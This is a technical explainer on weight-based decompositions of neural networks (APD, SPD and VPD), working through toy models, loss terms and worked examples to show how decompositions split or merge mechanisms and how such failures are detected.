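# How weight-based decompositions of neural networks fail, and how the failures are detected

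## How weights are decomposed, and what counts as a failure

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that rewrite a trained neural network's weights as a sum of smaller pieces, in the hope that each piece does one recognisable job. For this purpose, a network is a list of matrices with simple nonlinear functions between them. The numbers in the matrices are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and nobody can tell what the network does by reading them. Parameter decomposition is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations a network carries out and where in the network they happen.

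The existing parts of a network, such as single neurons or attention heads (which move information between words in a language model), often take part in several unrelated jobs. Much earlier work therefore studied activations, the intermediate values a network computes for a given input. One common tool is the transcoder, a wide layer with few units active at a time, which researchers train to imitate a layer of the network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder has a different functional form from the layer it replaces, which makes it hard to relate findings about the transcoder to the network's own weights. This matters for editing a network or predicting how it will behave on unfamiliar data.

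Decomposing the weights only makes sense if a network does not use all of them on every input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language companion from the company behind that work, gives the example of a model whose weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that has nothing to do with France, one should be able to take this fact out of the weights without hurting the output. A mechanism, in this literature, is a part of the network's computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. A component is a candidate for a mechanism: a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. The components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ have to add up to the weights $\theta^*$ of the target model, which is the trained network under study:

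$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c .$$

Ablating a component means removing it from this sum and running the network without it. A partial ablation instead multiplies the component by a number between 0 and 1, called its mask, where 1 leaves the component unchanged and 0 removes it.

### A network with a known answer

Any set of weights splits into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the sum alone settles very little. A small example shows what more is necessary. The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues devised in 2022, takes in five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to restore the five:

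$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Here $W$ has two rows and five columns, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The five inputs, called features, are usually zero, so few are active at once. After training, the five columns of $W$ can form a regular pentagon. Fitting five directions into two dimensions this way is called superposition.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that the right decomposition has one piece per column. Piece $c$ is a matrix with column $c$ of $W$ in its place and zeros elsewhere:

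$$Z^{(c)} = W_{:,c}\, e_c^\top ,$$

where $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. This is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors. Multiplying an input by a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ means taking the dot product of the input with $v$ and returning that single number times $u$. If only feature $c$ is active, one can put $Z^{(c)}$ in the place of the whole of $W$ and get almost the same output.

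$W$ can also be split into its two rows, each padded with zeros to form a rank-one matrix. This gives fewer pieces in total than splitting $W$ into columns. However, if the columns form a pentagon with one corner on the horizontal axis, the feature at that corner needs only the first row, while each of the other four needs both. An input with a single active feature therefore needs 1.8 pieces on average, compared with exactly 1 when $W$ is split into columns. The column decomposition is better because it uses fewer pieces per input, even though it has more in total. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, could not find the five columns, since it returns at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

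### APD: whole weight vectors

The first of the three methods, which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, is Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each of its components is as large as the whole network. On each input the method first estimates how much every component matters, and it does so with gradients, the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{i}\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

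The inner sum is a straight-line estimate of how far output $o$ would move if one removed component $c$; the rest averages over the $d$ outputs. APD then keeps only the $k$ components with the largest attributions, adds them up into a reduced weight vector $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network with that. (In the experiments $k$ fixes the number of active components for a batch of inputs, so that one input may get more than another.) Training adjusts the components to lower three losses:

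$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x|\theta^*), f(x|\kappa(x))\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p .$$

The first is a mean squared error that keeps the components close to the target weights. The second trains the few active components to reproduce the target model's output, where $D$ measures the distance between outputs. In the third, $s_c(x)$ is 1 for active components and 0 for the others, and the $\lambda$ are the singular values of the component's matrices, which are the sizes of the rank-one parts in their singular value decomposition. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, the sum can stand in for rank, and lowering the sum favours components that involve little computational machinery.

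To check the result on the toy model, Braun and colleagues used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two sets of vectors $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

MMCS matches each member of $A$ to the most similar member of $B$ and averages the similarities. In the toy model, $A$ holds the true columns of $W$ and $B$ holds the corresponding columns of the components; APD scored 0.998. MMCS ignores length, so a component that points in the right direction but is too small still gets the maximum score. It also ignores extra members of $B$, since only the closest matches count. The true columns of a language model are unknown, so researchers instead use MMCS to compare two runs of the same method.

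### SPD: rank-one pieces and random masks

APD has heavy costs. A hundred components take the memory of a hundred networks. The right $k$ is unknown outside toy models. And gradients can mislead: where a function has flattened out its slope is near zero, so the attribution is near zero too, even if removing the component would change a great deal. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed all three points in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix $W^l$ separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

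$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top .$$

Storing a subcomponent takes two vectors instead of a whole network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as superposition requires.

SPD replaces attributions and a fixed $k$ with causal importance, a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It indicates how much of the subcomponent must be kept to preserve the output. Measuring it directly would take too many ablations, so SPD trains an importance function to predict it. This function is a very small network for each subcomponent, whose only input is the dot product of $V_c^l$ with the activations arriving at the matrix.

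The importance then limits the mask without fixing it. For each subcomponent one draws a number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r .$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps a mask of 1. One with importance 0 gets a mask anywhere from 0 to 1, and one with importance 0.6 anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Writing $W'(r)$ for the weights after masking, the SPD loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}},$$

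with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(W^l_{ij} - \sum_c U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x|W'(r^{(s)})), f(x|W)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \sum_{l,c}|g^l_c(x)|^p .$$

The faithfulness term, averaged over the $N$ weights, again keeps the sum of the pieces close to the target weights. The stochastic term penalizes changes in the output under random ablation, over $S$ draws of the masks (one draw per step proved enough). The layerwise term does the same with one matrix masked at a time, because masking everything at once gives a noisy training signal. The last term is the importance penalty. Without it, the importance function could rate every subcomponent fully important on every input, in which case no mask would ever fall below 1 and the output would match the target model's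 without showing which subcomponents matter.

For language models, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model's output is a list of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). If the target model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the masked model gives it $q_i$, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero if the two lists match and grows large if the masked model gives a probability near zero to a token that is likely under the target model. For toy models, $D$ is a mean squared error.

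### One masked pass by hand

In an idealised version of the toy model, the columns have length 1 and lie at the corners of a pentagon, and every entry of $b$ is −0.31. Neighbouring columns have a dot product of 0.31, and columns two corners apart have a dot product of −0.81. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, the target model computes the dot products of column 1 with all five columns, (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), subtracts 0.31 from each, and sets any negative results to zero. The output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0).

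Suppose we decompose $W$ into its five columns, and the importance function correctly assigns importance 1 to the first piece and 0 to the other four. Suppose also that the random draws give these four the masks 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, which apply in both places where $W$ occurs.

1. The first multiplication gives column 1 unchanged, because the other inputs are zero and the first mask is 1.
2. The second gives the dot products with the masked columns: 1, 0.22, −0.16, −0.73 and 0.19.
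3. Subtracting 0.31 leaves 0.69, −0.09, −0.47, −1.04 and −0.12, and ReLU turns this into (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The masked model matches the target model exactly, and it would have done so with other draws too, because a masked neighbour can reach at most 0.31, which the constant cancels. If the importance function had wrongly given the first piece importance 0, however, the draw could have been 0.4. The mask applies twice, so the first output would have been 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.31, which is negative, and the feature would have vanished. Even an importance of 0.9 allows a mask of 0.9, which gives an output of 0.50 where the target model has 0.69. Errors like these raise the stochastic loss and push the importance of the first piece back towards 1.

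On the trained toy model, SPD found the columns. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 subcomponents. Five learned one column each, the other 15 shrank to almost nothing, and the MMCS was 1.000.

### Why every combination has to work

The check just done by hand, that no permitted set of masks changes the output, has a name. A decomposition has mechanistic faithfulness if every set of components that contains the important ones reproduces the target model's output. With partial ablation included, the condition is

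$$\text{for all } r \text{ with entries in } [0,1]: \quad f(x|W'(r)) \approx f(x|W).$$

This condition is much stricter than requiring the output to be preserved when all unimportant components are removed at once. For example, two components may push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important under the strict condition.

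The weaker demand also allows worthless decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) construct one by inventing, for every training input, a component that reproduces the target model's output on that input, with importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. They then add a last component, equal to the target weights minus all the invented ones, with importance 0 everywhere. The components sum to the target weights and each input needs only one of them, but the decomposition is a lookup table that someone could build without examining the target model's internals. The construction fails once the supposedly unimportant components can be added back in any combination, because the invented weights interfere with one another.

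The strict condition also has a practical advantage over the weak one. Suppose an analyst explains the network on one input with a set of components $S_1$ and on another with $S_2$, and wants to join the two explanations. This works only if the components in $S_1$ and $S_2$ together still give the right output on both inputs, and only the strict condition guarantees that they do.

### VPD: chosen masks, a frequency penalty and a remainder

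Nobody can test all values of $r$, and SPD relies on random samples. The 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds adversarial ones: an optimiser starts from some permitted masks and changes them step by step so as to make the output as wrong as it can. In training this search does not start afresh with each batch but carries its masks over and improves them by three steps at a time, which saves computing time. The full loss has five terms:

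$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

For a batch of $B$ text sequences with $T$ positions each, and writing $x_b$ for sequence $b$, the adversarial term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} D\big(f(x_b|W), f(x_b|W'_b(r))\big).$$

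The stochastic term has the same form with random $r$. On each training step, VPD masks a random selection of the weight matrices, from one to all of them, which does the job of SPD's separate layerwise term. These two terms are there for mechanistic faithfulness.

The next two terms act on the importances:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}|g^l_{b,t,c}|^p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}|g^l_{b,t,c}|^p\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'}|g^l_{b',t',c}|^p\Big).$$

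The importance penalty keeps the number of important subcomponents per position low. Its exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, because large values make optimisation easier and small values bring the penalty closer to a count of the important subcomponents. The frequency penalty grows more than proportionally with how often a subcomponent is important, so one subcomponent doing two jobs is penalised more than two subcomponents doing one each. This penalty is meant to keep each subcomponent simple. Being rank one does not guarantee this simplicity.

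The last term concerns the remainder, whatever the subcomponents of a matrix leave over:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U^l_c(V^l_c)^\top, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}(\Delta^l_{ij})^2 .$$

The pieces, including the remainder, add up exactly to the target weights by definition. The method fixes the remainder's importance at 0, so masks may cut it like any other unimportant piece. The loss term keeps the remainder small.

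### The language model that VPD decomposed

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They left out the matrices that translate tokens into vectors and back, and decomposed the other 24, six per layer, into 38,912 subcomponents. These 24 matrices hold about 28 million of the parameters. At the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were alive, meaning their mean importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, have an importance above zero at any one position in a text. The layers differ considerably. The second has 848 alive subcomponents, with about 19 above zero per position, and the fourth has 3,472, with about 92 above zero.

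Two details of the set-up affect how these figures should be interpreted. The importance function is now a single eight-layer transformer (the usual architecture of language models) that takes in the activations at all 24 matrices, instead of a set of small networks. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the target model has. The matrices that compute attention queries and keys are 768 by 768, but each received only 512 subcomponents. A sum of 512 rank-one matrices has rank at most 512, so if these matrices have full rank, part of each must be in the remainder.

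The usual measure of how well the pieces stand in for the model is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, the target model's cross-entropy of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen. Because differences in cross-entropy are hard to judge, the paper also reports how much of its training the target model had needed to reach the same score as the pieces.

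| Masks (remainder left out) | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, no masks | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks at 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important subcomponents in place, the model performs as well as it did about an eighth of the way through training. Random masks do better, probably because they keep, on average, half of each subcomponent with importance 0, which would not help if those subcomponents had no effect. In the language model, then, "unimportant" subcomponents seem to have a small effect, whereas in the idealised pentagon they had none.

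### Which part of the loss leads to which failure

A decomposition of a toy model fails if its components differ from the known mechanisms. In a language model the mechanisms are not known in advance, so a decomposition fails if it lacks one of the properties that the loss is meant to enforce, or if it nominally has them all but its components still do not correspond to mechanisms. Most of the known failures can be traced to a particular loss term or constraint.

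The importance penalty is involved in several failures. If it is too weak, several subcomponents become important for a computation that one could perform. If it is too strong, importance values fall below 1, the masks scale down weights that the network needs, and reconstruction gets worse. Bushnaq and colleagues saw both problems in a toy model with 100 features when they varied the penalty's coefficient in SPD. A single subcomponent can also hold two mechanisms without increasing the penalty if the mechanisms never act on the same input and their sum has rank one. VPD's frequency penalty discourages such mergers, but it favors any subcomponent that is rarely important, so in principle it could also favor splitting a single mechanism that the network uses often.

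APD has similar problems. If $k$ is larger than the number of mechanisms in use, APD spreads one mechanism over several components. The penalty on singular values also conflicts with reconstruction, and Braun and colleagues suspect this is why their components were smaller than the weights they should match.

SPD and VPD need no penalty on singular values, since every subcomponent has rank one by construction. But a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices is necessarily split into several subcomponents, which then have to be grouped to recover it.

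The reconstruction terms can miss failures because they test too few masks. Random masks rarely include the few combinations that do the most damage, so a decomposition can pass under random ablation and fail under adversarial ablation. Adversarial masks catch some of these failures, but using them risks rejecting a sound decomposition because the optimiser has added up many small, harmless disturbances. Both terms are averages over a batch, so they can be low despite large errors on a few inputs.

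The term that ties the subcomponents to the target weights is mostly harmless. But the leftover weights can have any rank, so they could hold computation that no subcomponent accounts for, and a squared error measures how large those weights are, not what they do.

Instability cannot be traced to a single term in the loss. The loss describes properties that a good decomposition should have, but it does not guarantee that only one decomposition has them. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can therefore find different components with similar losses. The coefficients $\beta$ set the trade-off between the terms, and for a language model, researchers have to choose them without a known correct decomposition to tune against.

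## One mechanism split into several components

A decomposition splits a mechanism when it spreads the mechanism over several components and marks each component as important on only some of the inputs that use the mechanism. A reader would then think the network has several specialised mechanisms when it has one general one. Researchers know this problem from transcoders, where they call it feature splitting. A transcoder with more units available can replace a broad unit with several narrower ones, which improves both its accuracy and its sparsity. The number of units it ends up with therefore depends heavily on how many the researchers allowed.

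Braun and colleagues argued in the APD paper that weight components should be immune to this splitting. Their example is a layer that applies a single linear map to every input. A transcoder can keep imitating this layer with ever narrower units. Weight components have to add up to the layer's matrix, so they argued that if components were added to gain sparsity, the sum would no longer equal the matrix. However, the lookup table from the previous section is a counterexample to this argument.

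### How a lookup table scores

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues construct a table that gives every training input its own invented component and puts the surplus weights into another component that is never important. The table contains no information about how the network works, and it has no component for an input outside the training set. Yet its components sum to the network's weights, its outputs are exact when only the important component is kept, and no decomposition could use fewer components per input.

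VPD's frequency penalty favours the table even more. Before averaging, a subcomponent that is important at $n$ positions in a batch adds $n\log_2(1+n)$ to this penalty, whereas $n$ subcomponents that are important once each add only $n$ in total. For a mechanism used at 1,000 positions, that is about 9,970 for a single subcomponent and 1,000 for a thousand invented ones. In the published run, the frequency penalty has half the weight of the importance penalty. With that weighting, the two penalties total about 5,980 for the single subcomponent and 1,500 for the thousand invented ones, so the correct decomposition is penalised about four times as much as the wrong one.

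So only the strict condition on ablations excludes the table, since the sum and the penalties both allow it. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument against splitting depends on that condition.

### The identity map in four pieces

The identity map in two dimensions, which returns every input unchanged, is about the simplest general mechanism one could try to split. Suppose the data contain only four inputs, unit vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. A sensible decomposition has two rank-one pieces, one for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical. It uses one piece for each of the inputs at 0 and 90 degrees and both pieces for each of the other two, an average of 1.5 pieces per input.

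A lookup table gets the average down to 1. It has four pieces,

$$P_\theta = v_\theta v_\theta^\top ,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the unit vector at angle $\theta$, and each piece returns its own input exactly. However, the pieces at 0 and 90 degrees already add up to the identity $I$, and so do the pieces at 45 and 135 degrees. All four make $2I$, and the decomposition needs a remainder of $-I$ to get back to the target.

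Now take the input at 0 degrees, $x = (1, 0)$. Its own piece has importance 1 and keeps a mask of 1. Everything else, including the remainder, has importance 0 and may get any mask between 0 and 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the masks of the pieces at 45 and 135 degrees, and $d$ the mask of the remainder. The piece at 90 degrees is perpendicular to $x$ and contributes nothing. The output is then

$$\Big(1 + \tfrac{a+b}{2} - d,\ \ \tfrac{a-b}{2}\Big),$$

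where the correct answer is $(1, 0)$.

| Mask at 45° | Mask at 135° | Mask of remainder | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.55, 0.25) | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1.0 |

The first two rows show the checks most people would think of first, which are running the network with only the important piece and running it with every piece switched on. The split passes both but fails when some of the unimportant pieces are present and others are absent. The output can then be too long, point the wrong way or vanish.

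If all masks are uniformly random, the squared error averages $1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6$, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.41 of the length of the correct output. The sensible decomposition into two pieces has no error under any permitted masks, so random ablation is enough to detect this split. An optimiser that picks the masks would find the worst error, 1.0, which is nearly two and a half times the typical one.

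The error grows as the mechanism is split into more pieces. With $N$ evenly spaced pieces, the sum is $\tfrac{N}{2}I$. If $s = \tfrac{N}{2} - 1$ is the surplus, the typical error is $\sqrt{s(s+1)/12}$ and the worst is $s$. For 100 pieces, the typical error is about 14 times the correct output and the worst is 49 times. The table also does not generalise. An input at 22.5 degrees lies halfway between two of the original four pieces, and using either piece alone leaves an error of 0.38.

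Halving the four pieces would avoid the surplus, since they would then add up to $I$. But the input at 0 degrees would need three of them, its own and the two diagonal ones, because each supplies part of the answer. The split would then need three important pieces per input, twice as many as the sensible decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point in the SPD paper when they explain why an importance penalty with exponent $p$ above 1 is safe. In a dictionary method, splitting one unit with activation 1 into two units with activation 0.5 halves the sum of squares. But if an important subcomponent is split in two, the network still needs both halves in full, so both keep an importance near 1 and the penalty roughly doubles.

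The original argument about the sum is right as long as no remainder or never-important component can absorb the extra weights. If one can, the protection has to come from the masks. APD has no random masks, but its gradient attributions are a partial safeguard. They measure how much each component affects the output, and the surplus component affects it a lot. In the four-piece example, the surplus component's attribution ties with that of the correct piece, and in finer splits it is the largest, so APD would select the surplus component as active and get the wrong output.

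### The identity map inside a trained network

The SPD paper has a test that closely resembles this example. Bushnaq and colleagues took the toy model of superposition and inserted an identity matrix between its two steps,

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b).$$

In the small version, five features pass through a 2 by 2 identity matrix $I$. A method that splits mechanisms might give $I$ five subcomponents, one per feature. The correct decomposition has seven subcomponents in total. Five are for the columns of $W$, and each is important only when its feature is present. The other two are for $I$, and both are important on nearly every input. $I$ needs at least two because it has rank two and each subcomponent has rank one.

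SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix and found those seven. The others shrank to negligible size. In a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions, SPD again split the identity matrix into as many pieces as the matrix has dimensions, for a total of 50 subcomponents. APD failed to find the correct mechanisms in this model, even though its components can have any rank, so it could in principle have returned the identity matrix as a single component.

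The five-piece answer would produce large errors, as the idealised pentagon from the previous section illustrates. Five pieces along the corners add up to $2.5I$, with a remainder of $-1.5I$. If the first feature is 1 and the masks restore all five pieces without the remainder, the first output is 2.19 instead of the target model's 0.69, and its two neighbours are about 0.46 instead of zero. Errors this large are hard to miss in training, so the test is fairly easy. It does show that SPD can leave a general linear map undivided when the map is exact and every input uses it. A language model is likely to contain many mechanisms that are only approximately general, where a split would cause smaller errors.

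### Does a larger budget produce more subcomponents?

Nobody knows the correct number of mechanisms in a language model, so Bushnaq and colleagues used a test that does not require it. If a method splits mechanisms whenever it has room, it should produce more components when more subcomponents are available. They decomposed their four-layer language model with VPD at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents, or about 19,500 to 156,000. For comparison, they trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model with about 4,000 and 32,000 units. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer at a time, and a cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers.

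The number of alive units grew almost in proportion to the budget for the transcoders, but stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four VPD runs. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same across the VPD runs, so the larger runs did not limit the number of alive units by getting worse on either measure. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same behavior in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a two-layer language model trained on simple stories.

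This is good evidence that VPD does not split mechanisms just because it has spare capacity. Even the smallest run had about three times as many subcomponents as it used, whereas the transcoders used nearly all the capacity they were given.

However, the count would also stay flat if VPD split mechanisms to the same extent in every run. The frequency penalty favours narrow subcomponents whatever the budget. If it caused VPD to split a common mechanism into three, the same split could occur at all four sizes, and comparing them would not reveal it. Detecting this would require varying the penalty and checking whether the new subcomponents were fragments of the old ones.

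In the sweep, a subcomponent counts as alive if it is active at least once per million tokens. The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition instead counts subcomponents with a mean importance above one in a million. Since importance cannot exceed 1, each of these must have an importance above zero more than once per million tokens. If "active" meant any importance above zero, the sweep should therefore have counted at least 9,972 at the original size, so it presumably used a higher cut-off. The comparison between the four sizes is still valid if they all used the same cut-off, but the count would miss fragments that are very rare or have only low importance, which are the kind an extreme split produces.

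### Matching subcomponents between runs

The number of units can grow without splitting, because a larger transcoder might find new features that the smaller one had no room for. To distinguish the two cases, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the output directions of objects in smaller and larger runs. For a transcoder unit, this direction is its output vector. For VPD, it is the vector $U$ of each subcomponent in the down-projection, the second matrix of an MLP layer (the part of a language model that processes each position separately). Two objects match if the cosine similarity of these vectors is above 0.5. If an object in the small run has more than one match in the large run, this suggests that the large run has split it.

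In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of units had more than one match in the larger one. The figure was 2.7% for the smallest VPD run matched against the largest.

For the transcoders this looks convincing. For VPD, the figure could also be low because a subcomponent that matches nothing in the other run cannot have several matches. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's similarity between runs of different sizes is low. Even between two runs that differ only in their random seed, the average best match for the $U$ vectors is 0.48, which is below the threshold, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. The test therefore doesn't separate how often VPD finds the same thing again from how often it splits what it finds.

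The relevant figure would be the percentage of matched subcomponents that have several matches. The published 2.7% is a percentage of all VPD's subcomponents, so it doesn't determine how many of the matched ones were split. If, hypothetically, 40% of the subcomponents had a match, about 7% of those would be split, but if only 5% had a match, more than half would be.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that their results are qualitatively stable for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which weakens the objection to VPD. Because the average best match is near 0.48, many more subcomponents should have a match at 0.3 than at 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 is still demanding, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04. If few subcomponents have several matches even at 0.3, the confound cannot explain everything. The actual percentage at 0.3 would be more informative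 than the one at 0.5.

Reversing the signs of both vectors of a rank-one matrix leaves the matrix unchanged, so two runs can find the same subcomponent with $U$ vectors whose cosine similarity is −1. The description of the test mentions plain cosine similarity. If the calculation took signs into account, it would have missed about half of all perfect matches for VPD, and when a subcomponent split into two parallel pieces, it would have detected both only a quarter of the time.

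Searching for near-parallel subcomponents within a single run would also help, because fragments of one mechanism should resemble one another whether or not a second run finds the same mechanism. For now, the capacity sweep is the stronger evidence, and the matching test adds little to it.

### How many mechanisms are in the output matrix?

The tests so far rely on an agreed definition of splitting. In one toy model, APD and SPD decomposed the same matrix differently, and the SPD paper concludes that the APD paper was wrong.

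Braun and colleagues built this model to compute more functions than it has neurons, a behavior they call compressed computation. It has 100 input features $x_i$ and should return $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. Each feature enters a 1,000-dimensional vector along a fixed random direction. A layer of 50 neurons reads from this vector through an input matrix and adds its results back through an output matrix. If each neuron served one feature, half the features would have no neuron. The trained model does better than that, apparently by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that every neuron serves several features.

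APD found 100 components, one for each feature, and each contained a part of both matrices. SPD also found 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, but it found 50 in the output matrix, and a single active feature made many of those 50 important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the 50 as one component of rank 50, the whole output matrix. On this reading, the network has 100 mechanisms for passing input to the neurons and one for computing the output from them, which APD had split into 100 parts.

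They think that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of $k$, the number of components it keeps active. The APD paper shows signs of this, since the batch-wide $k$ was sometimes too large for the number of active features. Braun and colleagues also tried removing half of the components at random while keeping those for the active features. The output usually changed little, but in some runs the error was noticeably larger because certain components also held part of the computation for a second feature.

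Geometry also favours the single component. The 100 features enter along directions that are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), since the space has 1,000 dimensions. The input matrix can therefore be divided into 100 pieces that each respond to only one feature. The output matrix receives only 50 numbers, one per neuron. A hundred patterns of neuron activity cannot be linearly independent in 50 dimensions, and a piece that did not respond to 99 of them would in general not respond to the last one either. Dividing the output matrix by feature therefore leaves pieces that respond to one another's inputs. The same happened with the four-piece identity map, which also had twice as many pieces as dimensions.

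Description length gives a more general reason. In principle, superposition could place $10^8$ feature directions in a two-dimensional space. If a 2 by 2 matrix acts on all of them, a feature-by-feature account lists $10^8$ components for an object that four numbers describe completely. Naming the component in use on a given input would alone take about 27 bits. No edit to the matrix could block only one of these features, because any change to the four numbers affects every direction in the plane except, at most, those along a single line. The $10^8$ components would correspond to features of the data, and the network has no separate mechanism for each.

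Treating the output matrix as one component is somewhat uninformative, even if it is correct, because it doesn't explain how 50 neurons return 100 results, which is the interesting question about this model. But a decomposition method is supposed to find divisions that the network has. If the output matrix really works as a single linear map, the explanation has to come from studying how the neurons interact.

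The case for SPD is weakened by the fact that its result depends on the settings. If the importance penalty is too high, SPD also splits the output matrix into roughly one piece per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues originally thought that either the split or the undivided matrix could be correct. They prefer the undivided matrix partly because the SPD decomposition matches the target model's weights more closely, and partly because it fits theoretical work that was unpublished at the time.

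*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a later post from a student project supervised by Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's authors, questions whether the model computes 100 functions with 50 neurons at all. The doubt concerns the path by which the input bypasses the neurons. The 100 random directions are not quite perpendicular, with typical dot products of about 0.03, so this path leaks a little of each feature into the outputs of the others. To match its labels, the layer has to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLU functions. In effect, the labels contain an unintended term that mixes the features.

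The paper of the same title separates the two parts of the task and reports that the model's advantage over one that represents only 50 of the functions grows with the size of the mixing term and disappears without it. Much of what the neurons learned may therefore be a correction that involves all features together. That would be consistent with an undivided output matrix, but it would also cast doubt on the split of the input matrix into 100 pieces, on which APD and SPD agreed. That split counted as correct because the model was thought to compute 100 separate functions. If it does not, both methods may have divided the matrix by input feature because the data present the features one by one.

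## Several mechanisms merged into one component

A decomposition can also fail in the opposite way, by merging several mechanisms into one component. A reader then mistakes them for a single mechanism, and an edit aimed at one changes the others too.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), the simplest way to divide up a weight matrix, often makes this error. It writes a matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

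where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, the input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. It needs no training, no data and no hyperparameters, so it is the natural baseline for the learned methods. For the pentagon in the toy model of superposition, where SVD has only two components for five mechanisms, those two are also arbitrary. Five unit columns spaced 72 degrees apart satisfy

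$$W W^\top = \sum_{c=1}^{5} W_{:,c}W_{:,c}^\top = \tfrac{5}{2}\, I .$$

The singular values are the square roots of this matrix's eigenvalues, so both equal $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. Because they are equal, any two perpendicular axes in the plane give a valid SVD. In a trained model, small irregularities would single out one pair of axes, but that pair would be no more meaningful than any other. Each axis the algorithm returns is perpendicular to at most one of the five columns, so removing either component disturbs at least four features.

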